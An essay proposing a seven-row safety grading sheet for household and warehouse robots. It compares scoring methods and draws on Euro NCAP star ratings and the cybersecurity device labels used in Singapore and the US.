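A failed test counts as 0 whoever ran it. Otherwise, a laboratory report confirming that the robot falls on people would earn a 3.

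| Row | Question for the maker | Evidence to accept | Test the buyer can run | Aisle | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Under what conditions does it do this job alone, and how often does a person step in? | Written operating conditions, with all hours and interventions | Count every intervention, including restarts and remote help | 2 | 1 |
| Asking approval | Which acts does it always ask about, and who may answer? | The list of acts and the false alarm rate | Set up an act from the list, then let the wrong person say yes | 2 | 2 |
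| Remote takeover | Who can steer it, and how will people nearby know? | Contract terms, identity check, longest permitted delay | Start and end a session, checking the light and the log | 2 | 2 |
| Stopping | What does it do after a pressed button, a crash, a failed motor or a dead battery? | A fault-response level for each, and the longest stopping time | With the maker present and the area clear, press stop while it walks with a load | 3 | 0 |
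| Network loss | What still works, and when does the fallback start? | The stated timeout and records of several hundred cuts | Cut every connection in the middle of the job | 2 | 2 |
| Records | Who holds the log, and can the buyer read it without the maker? | The list of fields and a sample file | Film a stop on a phone and compare it with the exported log | 2 | 1 |
| Updates | What did the maker test before release, and can the buyer go back? | Results for each graded task, before and after | Repeat the same ten runs after every update | 1 | 1 |

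### The same fall in two places

The warehouse counted six interventions in 400 supervised hours, or 1.5 per 100 hours. Even allowing for chance, that fits the maker's promise of at most three per 100 hours, so the robot gets a 2 for acting alone. It asked before lifting a bin with a hazard label and waited for the supervisor. The warehouse has turned off remote takeover, and its network staff checked that the robot rejects commands from outside. Updates get a 1 in both places because the first update hasn't arrived yet.

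The emergency stop cuts the power, and the robot falls. This is acceptable in the aisle because shelves line both sides, the robot never comes within 2.5 m of the gate at either end, and the gates unlock only when the robot is on the floor with its motors off. If it falls towards a gate while walking at 0.8 m per second, it travels about 0.5 m on the way down and then lies across another 1.63 m, its full height, which leaves almost 0.4 m between it and the gate. An independent safety engineer measured the distances and watched the stops, so the row gets a 3.

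The family ran all but one of its tests while the child was at her grandparents' house. For the other, the parents hid an empty pill box among the dishes and sat with her behind a closed gate at the far end of the living room. The robot sent a question to a parent's phone and ignored the child's shouted "yes". It also passed the connection and takeover tests. It gets a 1 for acting alone because the maker has results from other homes but none from this kitchen, and a 1 for records because the parents have to ask the company for any recording.

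Pressing stop in the kitchen makes the same 66 kg robot fall onto a floor where a child may be sitting. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards require a stop to introduce no new hazards, and this one does, so the grade is 0. If a later version sat down instead, ten clean stops in front of the parents would raise the grade to 2, but that still wouldn't be enough for this job without an independent test using a child-sized dummy.

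The sheet also omits overreliance, which Prather and Keller list among the main risks of home assistants. None of its seven rows covers a parent who starts leaving the robot to mind the child.

### Adding points or capping the use

Adding up the rows is the simplest way to combine them, but the total can favour a robot that falls when someone presses stop over one that sits down. The aisle gets 14 points out of 21 and the kitchen 9, which is the right order. Suppose, though, that the maker pays for independent tests of everything in the kitchen except stopping. Six rows rise to 3, stopping stays at 0, and the total becomes 18, or 86%. A rival robot that sits down and scores 2 in every row gets only 14.

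Giving stopping more weight barely helps. If stopping counts three times as much as any other row, the two robots tie at 18, and the rival wins only if stopping counts even more. A minimum total doesn't work well either, because a robot can score 18 with a zero in one row. The minimum would have to be 19, which would also reject the rival.

The weakest safety row should cap the permitted use. The first five rows are safety rows because a failure in any of them can hurt somebody directly.

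| Lowest safety grade | Permitted use, within the stated conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Trials only, with a trained adult watching and everyone else out of reach |
| 2 | Normal work, with a responsible adult on call |
| 3 | Unattended work |

A job can require more than this in a particular row, as the kitchen job does for stopping. The robot may therefore work in the aisle with a supervisor on call, but not in the kitchen. The family could lock the kitchen door and let the robot tidy while the child is at nursery, but those conditions would need their own profile. Someone would also have to remember to lock the door, whereas the warehouse gates stay shut by themselves.

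The cap has drawbacks. A maker with zeros in two safety rows gets no reward for fixing only one, and one badly run test can keep a good robot from being used. Printing all seven grades beside the permitted use gives the maker some credit for the first fix. A buyer can also repeat a doubtful test, as long as the sheet shows both results.

### How Euro NCAP treats a weak area

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars in Europe and awards them up to five stars, has had to solve the same problem. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores a car out of 100 in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Five stars require 80 points in every area, four stars 70, and so on down to 40 for one star. The thresholds are lower for crash avoidance in 2026 and for safe driving in 2026 and 2027.

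A car could earn 100, 100 and 95 points in the first three areas but only 45 for post-crash safety, which covers things like how easily rescuers can get people out. Its weighted average would be 92, but it would get one star. Euro NCAP uses the average only to choose the best cars in each class at the end of the year. A car that scores 80 in every area still can't get five stars if the crash tests show poor protection, marked red, for a body region such as the head or chest.

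The rule allows up to five spare points from one of the first three areas to fill a gap in a neighbouring area within that group, partly because two neighbouring areas may deal with the same kind of crash. A similar exchange between a robot's safety rows would be hard to justify, because promptly asking a question about a pill box does not help a child underneath a fallen robot.

Two other Euro NCAP rules would suit robots better. A car earns no points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it scores at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting the people it hits. The robot's sheet could make records a precondition in the same way, capping the score for acting alone at 1 until the buyer can read the log, because otherwise nobody can check the number of interventions. Euro NCAP can also withhold a rating if false alarms or aggressive steering corrections make a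 car unacceptable to drivers. A robot's grade should likewise be withheld if it asks for approval so often that its owner approves everything.

Euro NCAP also uses the maker's own figures. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, explains that a carmaker may predict the crash-test measurements, which the official test then checks. If the result is close enough, the prediction counts, even when the car did slightly worse. This avoids arguments over small variations between tests. For a robot's stopping distance, though, the buyer should use the longer of the predicted and measured figures.

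Cars have become much safer in crashes since Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, but laws and technology also changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its star ratings. Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars* reports complaints from industry executives that the standards go beyond what customers expect. Carmakers seem to take the ratings seriously, since they would have little reason to complain if they could ignore them. Their worry that the standards raise prices would apply to robots too, especially those that small makers sell in low numbers.

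### Labels for connected devices

Singapore's label for connected devices, such as routers and cameras, is a closer model for the 0 to 3 scale, because its four levels differ partly in who did the checking. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) sets them out as follows:

- Level 1: the maker declares that the device meets three basic requirements, such as having no universal default password.
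- Level 2: the maker declares that it meets all the mandatory requirements of an international standard.
- Level 3: a laboratory also analyses the software for common errors, known weaknesses and malware.
- Level 4: the laboratory also tries to break in.

A laboratory reviews the maker's paperwork at the first two levels but doesn't test the device.

Most makers seem to have chosen the easiest level. A presentation published by ITU (2023), the UN telecommunications agency, shows that 82% of applications were for Level 1 and only about 10% for Levels 3 and 4 combined. Wi-Fi routers made up about half of the devices. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026). Every home router sold in Singapore now has to reach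 Level 1, and the government expects to require Level 2 by the end of 2027 because Level 1 is too weak against more sophisticated attacks. Buyers will then get more security features but will still depend on the maker's declaration.

Less is known about buyers. In an early survey reported by OpenGov Asia, only half of the adults in Singapore had heard of the label. Half said they would consider buying a labelled device, but people don't always buy what they say they would consider. In an interview with Cybersecurity Magazine, Singapore's side said it tracks the number of labelled products, movement to higher levels, and public awareness. Those figures can't show whether people choose labelled devices in the shop, or whether attackers break into fewer of them.

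The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices, has provided little evidence so far. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created its framework in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's ties to China, and that UL Solutions stepped down that December. The FCC (2026) named the non-profit ioXt Alliance as the replacement in April, but still had to finalise how the programme would work. A robot label could stall in the same way if it relied on one organisation that some governments distrust. A buyer can fill in the seven-row sheet without waiting for such an organisation.

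### Will a family read seven rows?

Most families won't use a seven-row table. *Stay Smart*, by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, found that shoppers have trouble finding and using security information about smart devices, which leaves makers with too little reason to invest in security. Printing the table on the box would make it easy to find but not much easier to use.

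The box needs only one line, which follows from the cap: "Not for use around children. Weakest row: stopping, 0." A code beside it can lead to the full sheet. Singapore's label similarly carries one to four asterisks and a registration number, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* product list gives each device's level, issue date and expiry date. For a robot, a line about permitted use is better than asterisks because parents will know what to do when they read it, whereas two asterisks look like a reasonable score.

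The full sheet is still worth filling in, even if few families open it, because an insurer, a consumer magazine or a shop's purchasing department can read all seven rows and act on them for thousands of households. Singapore's router buyers benefit from Level 1 without knowing that it exists, because shops can't sell a home router that falls short of it. A regulator could likewise set minimum grades for robots in homes with children, once there are independent tests to support them.

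### What reopens the grade

A robot can change too much in a month for its grade to last as long as a car's star rating or Singapore's label. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of its three-year rating period and two more periods after that, so a car tested in 2026 could keep its stars until the end of 2034. Singapore's label lasts for as long as the maker supplies security updates, up to three years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. A robot's sheet should carry an expiry date, but five events should reopen the grade sooner.

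| Event | What to grade again |
|---|---|
| New task | Acting alone, asking approval, and stopping with the new load |
| New site | Every row that relies on a test at the old site |
| New software | Updates first, then every row the change could affect |
| Injury | All seven rows, with the robot out of use until then |
| Loss of the maker's service | Asking approval, remote takeover, network loss, records and updates |

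A site includes the people in it. If a baby learns to crawl or a grandfather with a walking frame moves in, the kitchen is a new site even if the room itself hasn't changed.

The severity of the response to an injury should depend on who gets hurt. Under LEA, the proposal for site-by-site permissions, a minor injury normally suspends the robot's permission, but Eide and Holt would revoke it after any harm to a vulnerable person. If a child counts as vulnerable, which seems reasonable, bruising one would end the robot's work in the kitchen, while bruising a warehouse worker would only interrupt its work in the aisle. An injury at another customer's site should also reopen the grade if that robot ran the same software, so the contract must require the maker to report such injuries.

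If the maker's service ends, the family can permanently switch off remote takeover and check that the robot refuses outside commands, as the warehouse did. Approval requests may have to move from the phone to a button on the robot. The updates row drops to 0 and stays there, because nobody will fix a security hole or a model that has started dropping plates. The robot should then work only offline, on the tasks it already has grades for.
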